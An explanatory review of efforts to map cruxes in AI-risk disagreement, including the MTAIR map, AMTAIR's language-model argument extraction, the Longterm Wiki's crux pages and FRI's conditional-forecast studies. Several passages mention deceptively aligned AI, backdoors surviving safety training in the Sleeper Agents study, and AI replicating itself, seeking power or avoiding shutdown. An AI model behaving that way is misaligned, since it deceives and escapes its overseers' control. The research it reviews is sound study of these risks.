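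The project's description of this path has no numbers, but invented ones show what they would add. Suppose one person gives a 30% chance that HLMI will be agentive and another gives 90%. They agree about everything else:

- There is a 50% chance that HLMI could redesign itself successfully.
- The chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if HLMI is agentive and can redesign itself, and 10% otherwise.
- The chance of a catastrophe is 20% after a fast takeoff and 5% otherwise.

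The first person's risk estimate is 7.6% and the second's is 9.9%. A gap of 60 percentage points at the start of the path has shrunk to 2.25 points at the end, because each step passes on only part of the difference:

0.6 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.0225.

Cruxes near the start of a long path therefore tend to matter less than they seem, unless they also affect the outcome by other routes. For example, agentive systems might also be harder to correct, which would make the crux about agency matter more. A map without numbers is still useful for finding these routes, but it doesn't show whether a crux changes the risk by two points or by twenty.

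### Why most of the map has no probabilities

MTAIR planned to ask experts for probabilities across the whole map. Users would then be able to replace any answer with their own and run the model with one expert's views or a weighted average of several. In 2021 this was still largely a plan, and the 2022 report describes only initial software that can take probabilities. The project also hoped to learn from readers' comments, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to its series of online posts, treats as a form of expert elicitation. Comments can reveal a missing hypothesis, but they don't replace asking every expert the same questions.

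The project's Analytica model calculates a risk, but it is built around Carlsmith's six premises rather than the full map.

Money was probably part of the reason. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for one year, and team members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers, with some grant support later. Editing the full model also required an expensive software licence.

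Even a well-funded team would have struggled with the number of questions. A yes-or-no event that depends on *k* other yes-or-no events needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of answers. An event with five arrows leading into it needs 32, so each expert would have to give 320 for ten such events. Carlsmith needed only six because his argument follows a single branch, on which every earlier premise is true. Putting probabilities on a large map requires limiting the arrows into each box or using a rule that fills in most of the combinations.

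### Extracting arguments with language models

Valentin Meyer's thesis project, AMTAIR, tries to automate the work that MTAIR did by hand. It uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network, which is a set of events joined by arrows, with a probability table for each event. If the events are *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, the probability of any complete set of outcomes is

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ),

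where an event's parents are the events whose arrows point to it.

The system first uses a language model to list the text's claims and the connections between them, and a person can correct this structure before any numbers are added. The system then adds probabilities, with a plain-language description next to each number so that users can trace it back to the text. A word such as "likely" can become a range instead of a single value. This order is sensible because a missing connection is much easier to notice before the diagram is full of numbers.

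The thesis chapter *Discussion* describes a typical failure. In the example passage, current methods might achieve alignment, but economic incentives favour capabilities over safety, so technical solutions alone look insufficient. A human reader sees one argument, but the system might record a claim about alignment and another about incentives, with nothing to connect them. In the resulting network, stronger commercial pressure would not affect whether alignment succeeds, although the passage's main point is that it does.

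Meyer found that such failures are most common when the author leaves a connection implicit. Some occur where the text really is ambiguous, and running the extraction several times can help find these places. The chapter also lists weaknesses that Meyer expects on theoretical grounds, such as giving too much weight to claims near the start of a document or to authors who sound authoritative.

The accuracy of the extraction is hard to judge from the chapter. Its "Red-Teaming Results" section proposes tests, such as feeding the system contradictory or circular arguments, but reports no outcomes. The chapter says that early results favour formal models over intuition, but elsewhere leaves empirical validation to future work. A good test would have two people map the same text independently, then check whether the system's map differs from theirs more than theirs differ from each other.

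The summary of Carlsmith's argument in another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, shows why such checks are needed. It gives the familiar total of 5%, but the numbers behind that total have changed. Its six probabilities are 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, which multiply to 6.4%. Only the third and fourth match Carlsmith's own numbers. Several of the premises have changed as well. For example, "by 2070" has become "this century". The chapter presents this as a summary and not as the system's output, so it isn't evidence of how well the extraction works.

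AMTAIR has trouble with premises that authors leave unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, the December 2025 study of podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues had language models supply the missing premises. This makes their method better at discovering cruxes, but it also introduces a new kind of error, because a model can supply a plausible premise that the speaker would reject. Speakers are the best judges of their own unstated premises, so anyone using the method for a registry should ask them to confirm their entries.

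Both methods still require elicitation. A Bayesian network also needs the probability that a conclusion is true if one of its premises is false, and most writers never state it.

### Lists of questions and lists of risks

A public list is easier to produce than a network. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Crux List*, a 2023 blog post, collects many questions on which someone's view of AI risk might depend. It is a good place to look for candidate cruxes, especially for someone whose model has only a few steps. But most of the work of building a registry would remain. Someone would have to make each question precise, find out who gives which answer, and link the question to an event in a model.

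The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks rather than cruxes. Its first version, from 2024, gathered 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks and classified them by cause and by subject. An entry records that somebody has described a risk. A sceptic can accept that and still consider the risk negligible, so the repository cannot show where people disagree. It can, however, help modellers find events they left out, which sensitivity analysis cannot detect. Someone using Carlsmith's model, for example, could check the repository for risks that bypass all six premises.

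### A registry written by language models

The Longterm Wiki comes closest in design to a registry of AI cruxes. Its *About This Wiki* page describes about 550 pages, with separate data files for cruxes, probability estimates and the positions of individual experts. It is meant for funders, researchers and policymakers deciding where to put more money or time. Its creator has said that language models wrote all of it, and that a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's model.

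Longterm Wiki's *AI Accident Risk Cruxes* gives a probability of 15% to 55% for mesa-optimization, a range that combines the top and bottom rows of a table of positions.

| Position | Probability | Holders named |
|---|---:|---|
| Likely in advanced systems | 35–55% | Evan Hubinger, some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Possible but uncertain | 30–40% | Paul Christiano |
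| Unlikely to result from the usual training method | 15–25% | Some machine learning researchers |

These percentages may be the probabilities that each of three positions is right, although the wiki's introduction presents them as researchers' estimates of how likely mesa-optimization is. The midpoints are 45%, 35% and 20%, which add up to exactly 100%. On this reading, 15–25% is the chance that the sceptics are correct, which fits the page's flowchart, where the "yes" arrow is labelled 35–55% and the "no" arrow 15–25%. The headline range would then run from the probability of one answer to the probability of its opposite, and would be unsuitable for a risk model.

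The cited source does not support the range. The wiki links to a page about a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*. Its abstract covers when a trained model will itself be an optimizer and what its objective will be, but gives no probability. The wiki also cites the paper for the claim that nobody has clearly detected mesa-optimization in frontier models, but a 2019 paper cannot support a claim about models built years later. The percentages are probably guesses by a language model, attached to the names of real researchers.

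The entry on deceptive alignment has similar problems. A deceptively aligned AI system strategically behaves well during training while having different objectives, which it pursues after deployment. The wiki gives a range of 15% to 50%. It assigns 30–50% to the view that deceptive alignment is "very likely", although an event with a 30% probability is more likely not to happen. Again, the figure makes more sense as the chance that the view is right. The wiki names Eliezer Yudkowsky as holding this view but doesn't link the percentage to anything he has said.

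The page's main evidence is Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, in which researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models and found that safety training did not remove them. This is relevant to whether developers could remove deception, but the study did not measure how often deception would arise without anyone planting it, so it cannot support a range of 15–50%.

Other pages of the same wiki give different ranges. A preview on *About This Wiki* puts expert estimates of deceptive alignment at 5–90%. Longterm Wiki's *Deceptive Alignment Decomposition Model* multiplies the probabilities of five conditions (mesa-optimization, misalignment, awareness, deception and survival) to get 0.5–24%, with a central estimate of 5%. Different definitions could explain some of the variation, but readers have no obvious way to choose between the ranges.

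The decomposition can also be used to check the crux page. If deceptive alignment requires mesa-optimization and four further conditions, it must be less likely than mesa-optimization alone. Someone at the top of both ranges on the crux page would give 55% to mesa-optimization and 50% to deceptive alignment. The probabilities of the other four conditions must then multiply to 50% ÷ 55%, or 91%, so they average about 98% each. Few people would knowingly accept four such confident judgements, but the problem is easy to miss because the flowchart on the crux page has no arrow from mesa-optimization to deceptive alignment.

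According to the decomposition page, halving any one condition would halve the total. This is true of every model that multiplies its inputs, so it isn't a reason to work on one condition first. The page recommends concentrating on detection and survival as the most tractable conditions, but that claim about tractability needs its own evidence.

### Where the survey figures come from

Some of the crux page's other numbers come from real surveys but were copied carelessly into the wiki. The page gives the median estimated probability of an AI catastrophe as 5–35% across groups, but the highest median in its own table is 30%. The 35% appears only at the top of a range of means.

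The same table gives safety researchers a median of 20–30%, with a sample of about 100. The source is Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which reports 44 replies to two questions sent to about 117 people. One question was about existential risk from too little technical safety research, and the other was about risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The wiki lists the two questions again in separate rows, with medians of 20% and 30% and samples of about 50. The 20–30% range therefore seems to combine two medians from one group of 44 people, and a reader could easily mistake the three rows for three surveys. Elsewhere on the page, the wiki credits the same range to a different survey, by the research group AI Impacts.

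The 5% for machine learning researchers in general is better supported. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, thousands of people answered one of three versions of the extinction question in 2023, and each version had a median of either 5% or 10%. The wiki reports only the 5%, which makes the researchers look more united and slightly less worried than they were.

The wiki's treatment of deceptive alignment has something for nearly every field of a registry entry, but an analyst could use little of it in its current form.

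| Field | What the crux page has | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | Is deceptive alignment "a likely failure mode"? | No threshold for "likely" |
| Time frame | "Advanced capabilities" in the statement, and 2–7 years in a separate table | Unclear what happens within 2–7 years |
| Range, and whose it is | 30–50%, held by Yudkowsky and some MIRI researchers | No source, and an unclear meaning |
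| Evidence | *Sleeper Agents* | Does not bear on how often deception arises |
| Model event | An arrow to how tractable alignment is, and from there to research priorities | No path to a catastrophe |
| Dependence on other cruxes | An arrow from awareness of being in training or testing | No arrow from mesa-optimization |
| What would resolve it | Resolvable in "years" | A duration, where the field needs an observation |
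| Date of revision | 30 January 2026 | None |

The entry on mesa-optimization is more specific about how the disagreement could be resolved. It lists observations that should change people's minds, including interpretability research that reveals optimization inside a model and theoretical results about when training produces it.

Automated quality control did not catch these errors. The wiki rates the crux page 6.8 out of 10 for rigour, where 7 or more is supposed to be exceptional. The page's "Official Website" link leads to an article about an unrelated game. The validation rules listed in *About This Wiki* check things such as formatting and internal links, but none compares a number with its source. A useful rule would require a short quotation with every range, so that a program could search for the quotation in the cited document. A person would still have to judge whether the quotation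 supports the range, but an invented number would be much easier to spot.

The wiki's future is uncertain too. In June 2026, the founder of QURI, the small research organisation that hosted the wiki, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the organisation would have no full-time employees. The announcement names three projects that will keep running and two that will close, and the Longterm Wiki is in neither group. A registry loses value quickly if nobody revises it, particularly for cruxes that new experiments can shift within months.

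MTAIR's map is a better starting point than the Longterm Wiki. The map's connections are carefully considered, but it mostly lacks numbers, while the wiki has many numbers that its sources do not support. An analyst can see that a probability is missing and ask for it, but an invented range looks finished, so people may use it without checking.

### Asking people directly

Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts avoids this problem because the experts reported their own views. They rated common objections to AI safety, said whether they knew certain concepts, and responded to arguments for taking the risks seriously. Field found two broad groups of views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

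The groups disagreed less about whether catastrophic risks from AI deserve attention than about particular claims, such as whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Across the whole sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 11 safety researchers rated the claim about turning off an AI, so one of them switching from strong disagreement to strong agreement would have moved their average by almost 0.4 points. That is still much smaller than the 1.6-point gap between them and the academics.

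The clearest candidate for a crux in these results is therefore whether people could correct or shut down a misbehaving system. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed with each other about the related premise on disempowerment, and he and the superforecasters disagreed about it too.

Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned participants were generally the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already worry may also be more likely to read about them, in which case explaining the concepts would make few people more concerned. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it measured familiarity and concern at the same time.

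If someone has considered instrumental convergence and rejected it, their answer belongs in a registry's range for that crux. But a quick answer on a five-point scale from someone who has never heard of it may be a poor guide to what they would think after an hour with the arguments. A survey for a registry should therefore record who already knew each crux, explain it, and ask for an estimate of the overall risk before and after the explanation.

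## Forecasts that measure how much a crux matters

Field's survey recorded which claims AI experts dispute, but not how much a different view of them would change anyone's estimate of the risk. Measuring that requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability that a crux turns out to be true and the probability of catastrophe if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected such forecasts in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants. The two camps spent two months looking for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together by 2030. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each camp, by about 5%.

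### Two camps, eight weeks

The study followed a forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged closely enough with each other's arguments, so FRI recruited a smaller group and asked each participant to do more.

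*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

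For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than they expected after the release of GPT-4.

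A lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since by the end of the project each camp could list most of the other's best arguments. But one reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed an important gap. The sceptics' list of the concerned camp's arguments left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned participants had put that claim first on their own list, and it is also Soares's objection to Carlsmith's model.

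The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions, some of them fuller versions of the quick ones. Participants gave the probability *q* that the answer would be yes, and the risk *r*₁ of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers then worked out the risk *r*₀ after a no from the participant's overall estimate *r*:

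*r*₀ = (*r* − *q* × *r*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*).

### Scoring how far an answer moves a belief

FRI's value of information (VOI) is the expected change in one person's belief. Unlike the VOI of a decision, it involves no choice and no price. The formula is

VOI = *q* × D(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*r*₀, *r*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

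D(*x*, *r*) = *x* log(*x* ÷ *r*) + (1 − *x*) log[(1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *r*)].

The logarithms are base 10. D is the improvement someone should expect in their logarithmic forecasting score if they switch from *r* to *x* and *x* is right.

Suppose a person puts the risk at 20% and considers a crux equally likely to be true or false. Their estimate would rise to 30% if the crux is true and fall to 10% if it is false. D is 0.0122 for the rise and 0.0159 for the fall, so the VOI is the average of the two, about 0.014.

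That number means little alone, so FRI divides it by the VOI of the best possible question, which is whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. The maximum is

−[*r* log *r* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *r*)],

or 0.217 for someone at 20%. The crux in the example therefore scores 6.5% of the maximum. This is a useful yardstick for the scores below, since few people would call a question trivial if it had even odds and one answer meant three times the risk of the other.

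Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of the forecasts were very low, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. Raw VOI is still hard to compare between the camps. Its maximum is 0.244 for someone who puts the risk at 25% but 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, because a person who is nearly sure there will be no catastrophe expects to learn little even from being told the answer.

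The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. The gap between their estimates *x* and *y* is the divergence in both directions, D(*x*, *y*) + D(*y*, *x*), which simplifies to

G(*x*, *y*) = (*x* − *y*) × (log odds of *x* − log odds of *y*).

VOD is the present gap minus the gap they should expect after learning the answer:

VOD = G now − [*q̄* × G if yes + (1 − *q̄*) × G if no].

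The two people usually disagree about *q*, so FRI uses a compromise, *q̄*, computed from the geometric mean of their odds. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning the pair should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and divergent if its VOD is negative. The percent of maximum is VOD divided by the current gap, so a question that ended the disagreement would score 100%.

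In an example from the report's appendix, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. They agree that the risk is 60% if someone builds AGI, but Alice is 99% sure someone will and Bob is 99% sure no one will. If no one does, Alice stays at 60% and Bob drops to 0.4%. The gap between them is 1.28 now. It falls to zero if someone builds AGI and rises to about 1.53 if no one does. Here *q̄* is 50%, so the expected gap is 0.77. The VOD is therefore about 0.5, or 40% of the current gap.

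However, neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% probability. By Alice's own probability, the answer will almost certainly end the disagreement, but by Bob's, the expected gap rises from 1.28 to about 1.52, which makes the crux divergent. A VOD score is therefore a forecast based on a compromise probability that may not match anyone's belief.

### What each camp wanted to know

The table covers only questions that resolve by 2030. It lists the questions with the highest raw VOI for each camp, along with the sceptics' figures for the replication question.

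| Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Concerned participants (25% overall)** | | | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
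| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
| **Sceptics (0.10% overall)** | | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| An AI intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
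| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |

Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and may not be consistent with each other. That is why the concerned participants' medians on replication were 25% after a yes and 23% after a no, although their overall median was also 25%.

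Of these near-term questions, each camp's top one is whether people who now agree with them will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, not as a reason in itself. The two camps trusted different people to notice that evidence. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimate, whatever the researchers did. These questions are disappointing cruxes for a registry because they don't identify the evidence that would change the experts' minds, so an analyst could not attach them to any event in a risk model.

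Some popular topics scored zero for the median member of both camps. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require developers to test AI before deployment, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

A question can also score zero because it is poorly worded. Both camps considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One concerned participant wrote that such examples would not be very difficult to produce.

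VOI also gives little weight to what FRI calls red flags, alarming events that people consider very unlikely. If AI killed people in two separate incidents, with a larger death toll in the second, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave such incidents only a 0.25% chance, so the question scored 0.01% of the maximum. A research funder might reasonably ignore such an unlikely red flag, but an early-warning system should still include it.

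A crux may also score low because forecasters misjudge how likely it is. FRI recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned participants' probabilities for each crux while keeping the sceptics' conditional estimates of the risk. The median score for the replication question rose about 120-fold, moving the question from eighth place to second. If the concerned participants are right about how likely that finding is, the sceptics should expect to learn much more from the question than they think.

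### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The strongest convergent crux was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models could devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". This question, in its quick or longer version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

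FRI illustrated the result with the median-scoring pair, a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they do | 15% | 31.5% | – |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22%. On the logarithmic measure, the expected gap is 5.35% smaller than the present one. Applied to the present gap of 22.7 percentage points, that is a reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the two gaps directly in percentage points gives a slightly smaller reduction of about 1.0 point.

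A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly move. Only a no would bring them closer, by making Yael less worried. Most of the expected convergence between the two camps also comes from a no. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely.

The low score is partly due to the measure. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to move their forecasts in a particular direction, because they would already have changed them. During the study, one sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that the forecast was already too low and should be ten times higher.

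For the same reason, a crux can be convergent only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. If they agree on *q*, each person's two conditional estimates average to their present estimate. On FRI's measure, the average of two gaps is never smaller than the gap between the averages, so the expected gap cannot shrink. Yael's own 31.5% implies no expected reduction in points, while Blake's 15% implies a reduction of 1.8.

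FRI's results fit this rule. The median forecast for a theoretical solution to alignment was 5% in both camps, and the question was divergent, with a median score of −1.95%. A larger disagreement about *q* allows a better score. On the replication question, Flint, a sceptic, put the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley, a concerned participant, put it at 55%. Learning the answer would close 23% of their gap in expectation, mainly because Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 24% after a no.

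By the same rule, two people who share a view of the next few years but differ about the end of the century will find few convergent cruxes that resolve soon, however hard they look. A low VOD in such a case reflects the kind of disagreement they have rather than a poor search.

### Answers that would push the camps apart

The most divergent question was whether the alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Riley gave this a 20% chance, and Riley's own risk estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it did not. Claire, the sceptic in the median pair, put the risk at one in a billion and would not change that estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, they should expect the gap between their own estimates to grow by about 10%.

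A divergent crux can still be very informative. For the concerned participants, the question with the highest VOI, at 8.93% of the maximum, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. They gave this a median chance of 43%, and the sceptics gave it 2%. The question was also one of the most divergent, with a score of −5.34%.

The participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought the growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others saw it as a warning of more dangerous systems to come. They were similarly split over the replication question. A few concerned participants saw a yes as partly good news, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

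A registry entry for a question like this needs to record whether rapid growth would raise or lower each person's estimate of the risk. If it records only the chance of rapid growth, a reader may assume that everyone who expects growth also thinks it would increase the danger.

### Longer horizons and different standards of evidence

FRI concluded that most of the disagreement about 2100 did not come from different expectations about 2030. Forecasts over a longer period explained more of it. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

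| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the medians imply a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. These are closer than their medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100, where the concerned participants' figure at the end of the project was about 170 times the sceptics'. The question about bad outcomes covers a wider set of outcomes and has a later deadline. Widening the outcomes alone cuts the ratio to less than 5, and extending the deadline as well cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider set increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline reduces it, to 10.

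The two camps were furthest apart on extinction. The concerned participants gave a median chance of 12% that powerful AI would intentionally cause it by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains some, but not most, of this gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned participants still gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

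Timing also matters a great deal. Both camps expected very capable AI by 2100, but the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, and they expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned participants.

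Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. Each camp thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

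This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the researchers' reading of participants' comments and is weaker than the evidence for the differences in timing. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised two good objections. One was that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only this one. The other was that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because the historical record supports the other side. A study of the same people on an unrelated topic could test both.

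### Asking experts for better questions

The cruxes in the adversarial collaboration came from debates between opponents. FRI also tried interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewee then named events that would significantly change the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these probabilities depended on an earlier event in the list, so the answers formed a branching tree.

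The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each event and said how the event would change their estimate of extinction risk. To see whether the interviews were worthwhile, the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms.

| Question | Origin | Average percent of maximum VOI |
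|---|---|---:|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platform | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet about the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .025). The ratio was 11 for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that result was not significant. The 6.34% question seems to belong to the later group. The best near-term question, about freedoms, is precisely defined. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems froze the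 assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

This comparison is a weak test of the interviews. The platform questions were the ones with the most forecasters, and people often forecast a question because it interests them, not because the answer would reveal much about extinction. A harder test would compare the interview questions with ones that someone spent an afternoon trying to make informative. The scores are also averages over eight people, so one person with a strong reaction can raise them considerably. The 6.34% is therefore not directly comparable with the medians from the adversarial collaboration.

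The people who scored the questions had not proposed most of them. The interviewed experts were highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Questions about concrete harm scored well with both groups, which makes them good candidates for a shared registry. The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether developers had managed to align advanced AI.

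The method is expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work.

### How far to trust the scores

With 11 people in each camp, one unusual participant can change the order of the cruxes. FRI tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. The concerned participants' top two questions, about rapid economic growth before 2070 and about the alignment researchers, nearly always stayed near the top. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the new groups, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance.

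Readers can't add the scores together because the researchers did not measure how the cruxes correlate. Resolving ten cruxes worth 5% each might not resolve half of the disagreement. For example, if evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, they are also more likely to find that it can deceive people, so the second finding would add less than it would alone. Other combinations of cruxes could matter more than the sum of their scores.

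Conditional forecasts are hard to make, particularly when the risk is tiny. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has to decide, with no experience of similar cases, whether an event they consider very unlikely would raise it to 0.2% or to 1%. The researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for being logically inconsistent.

Longer thought could also reverse a question's effect on the forecast. The concerned participants first spent about ten minutes on the question about two increasingly deadly incidents, and their median risk estimate given a yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%. A yes had initially raised their estimate of the risk but now lowered it, perhaps because they had thought more about how society would respond. Participants spent an hour on only four questions, so the quick scores for the other cruxes may be just as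 unstable.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants expected their estimates to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies. Yet during the study, several lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers had started to pay attention.

The conditional forecasts can reflect both what an event would cause and what it would reveal about the risk. If the US government passes strict AI rules, the rules might reduce the risk, but their passage might also suggest that something alarming has happened. Most participants seem to have taken both into account in their estimates. A high VOI therefore means that an event is worth watching, but doesn't show whether bringing it about would make people safer.

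FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and the funder's staff helped choose one of the camps. This is a sensible way to study a disagreement, but it leaves out people with estimates between the two extremes, who may have different cruxes. The percentages describe these 22 people, not AI researchers or forecasters in general.

### Where the cruxes stand in 2026

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The forecasts were two and a half years old by then, but nearly all the questions stay open until 2030.

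The replication question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at its deadline, so early news about it is more likely to widen the disagreement between pairs like Blake and Yael than to narrow it. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that state-of-the-art models can do all three things in the question, so a dramatic incident, such as AI agents breaking into outside computers, would not be enough by itself.

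The question about power-seeking has a lower threshold. It resolves yes if a developer tries to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system has shown at least one listed behaviour, such as hacking, manipulating people, or taking large amounts of computing power without permission. The concerned participants gave this a 30% chance by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 5%. If it happened, the groups would still disagree widely, with median risk estimates of 30% for the concerned participants and 0.20% for the sceptics.

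According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters, the more sceptical group, had given a probability of 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. This is stronger evidence of poor forecasting if the figure covers many separate results than if it covers a few, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

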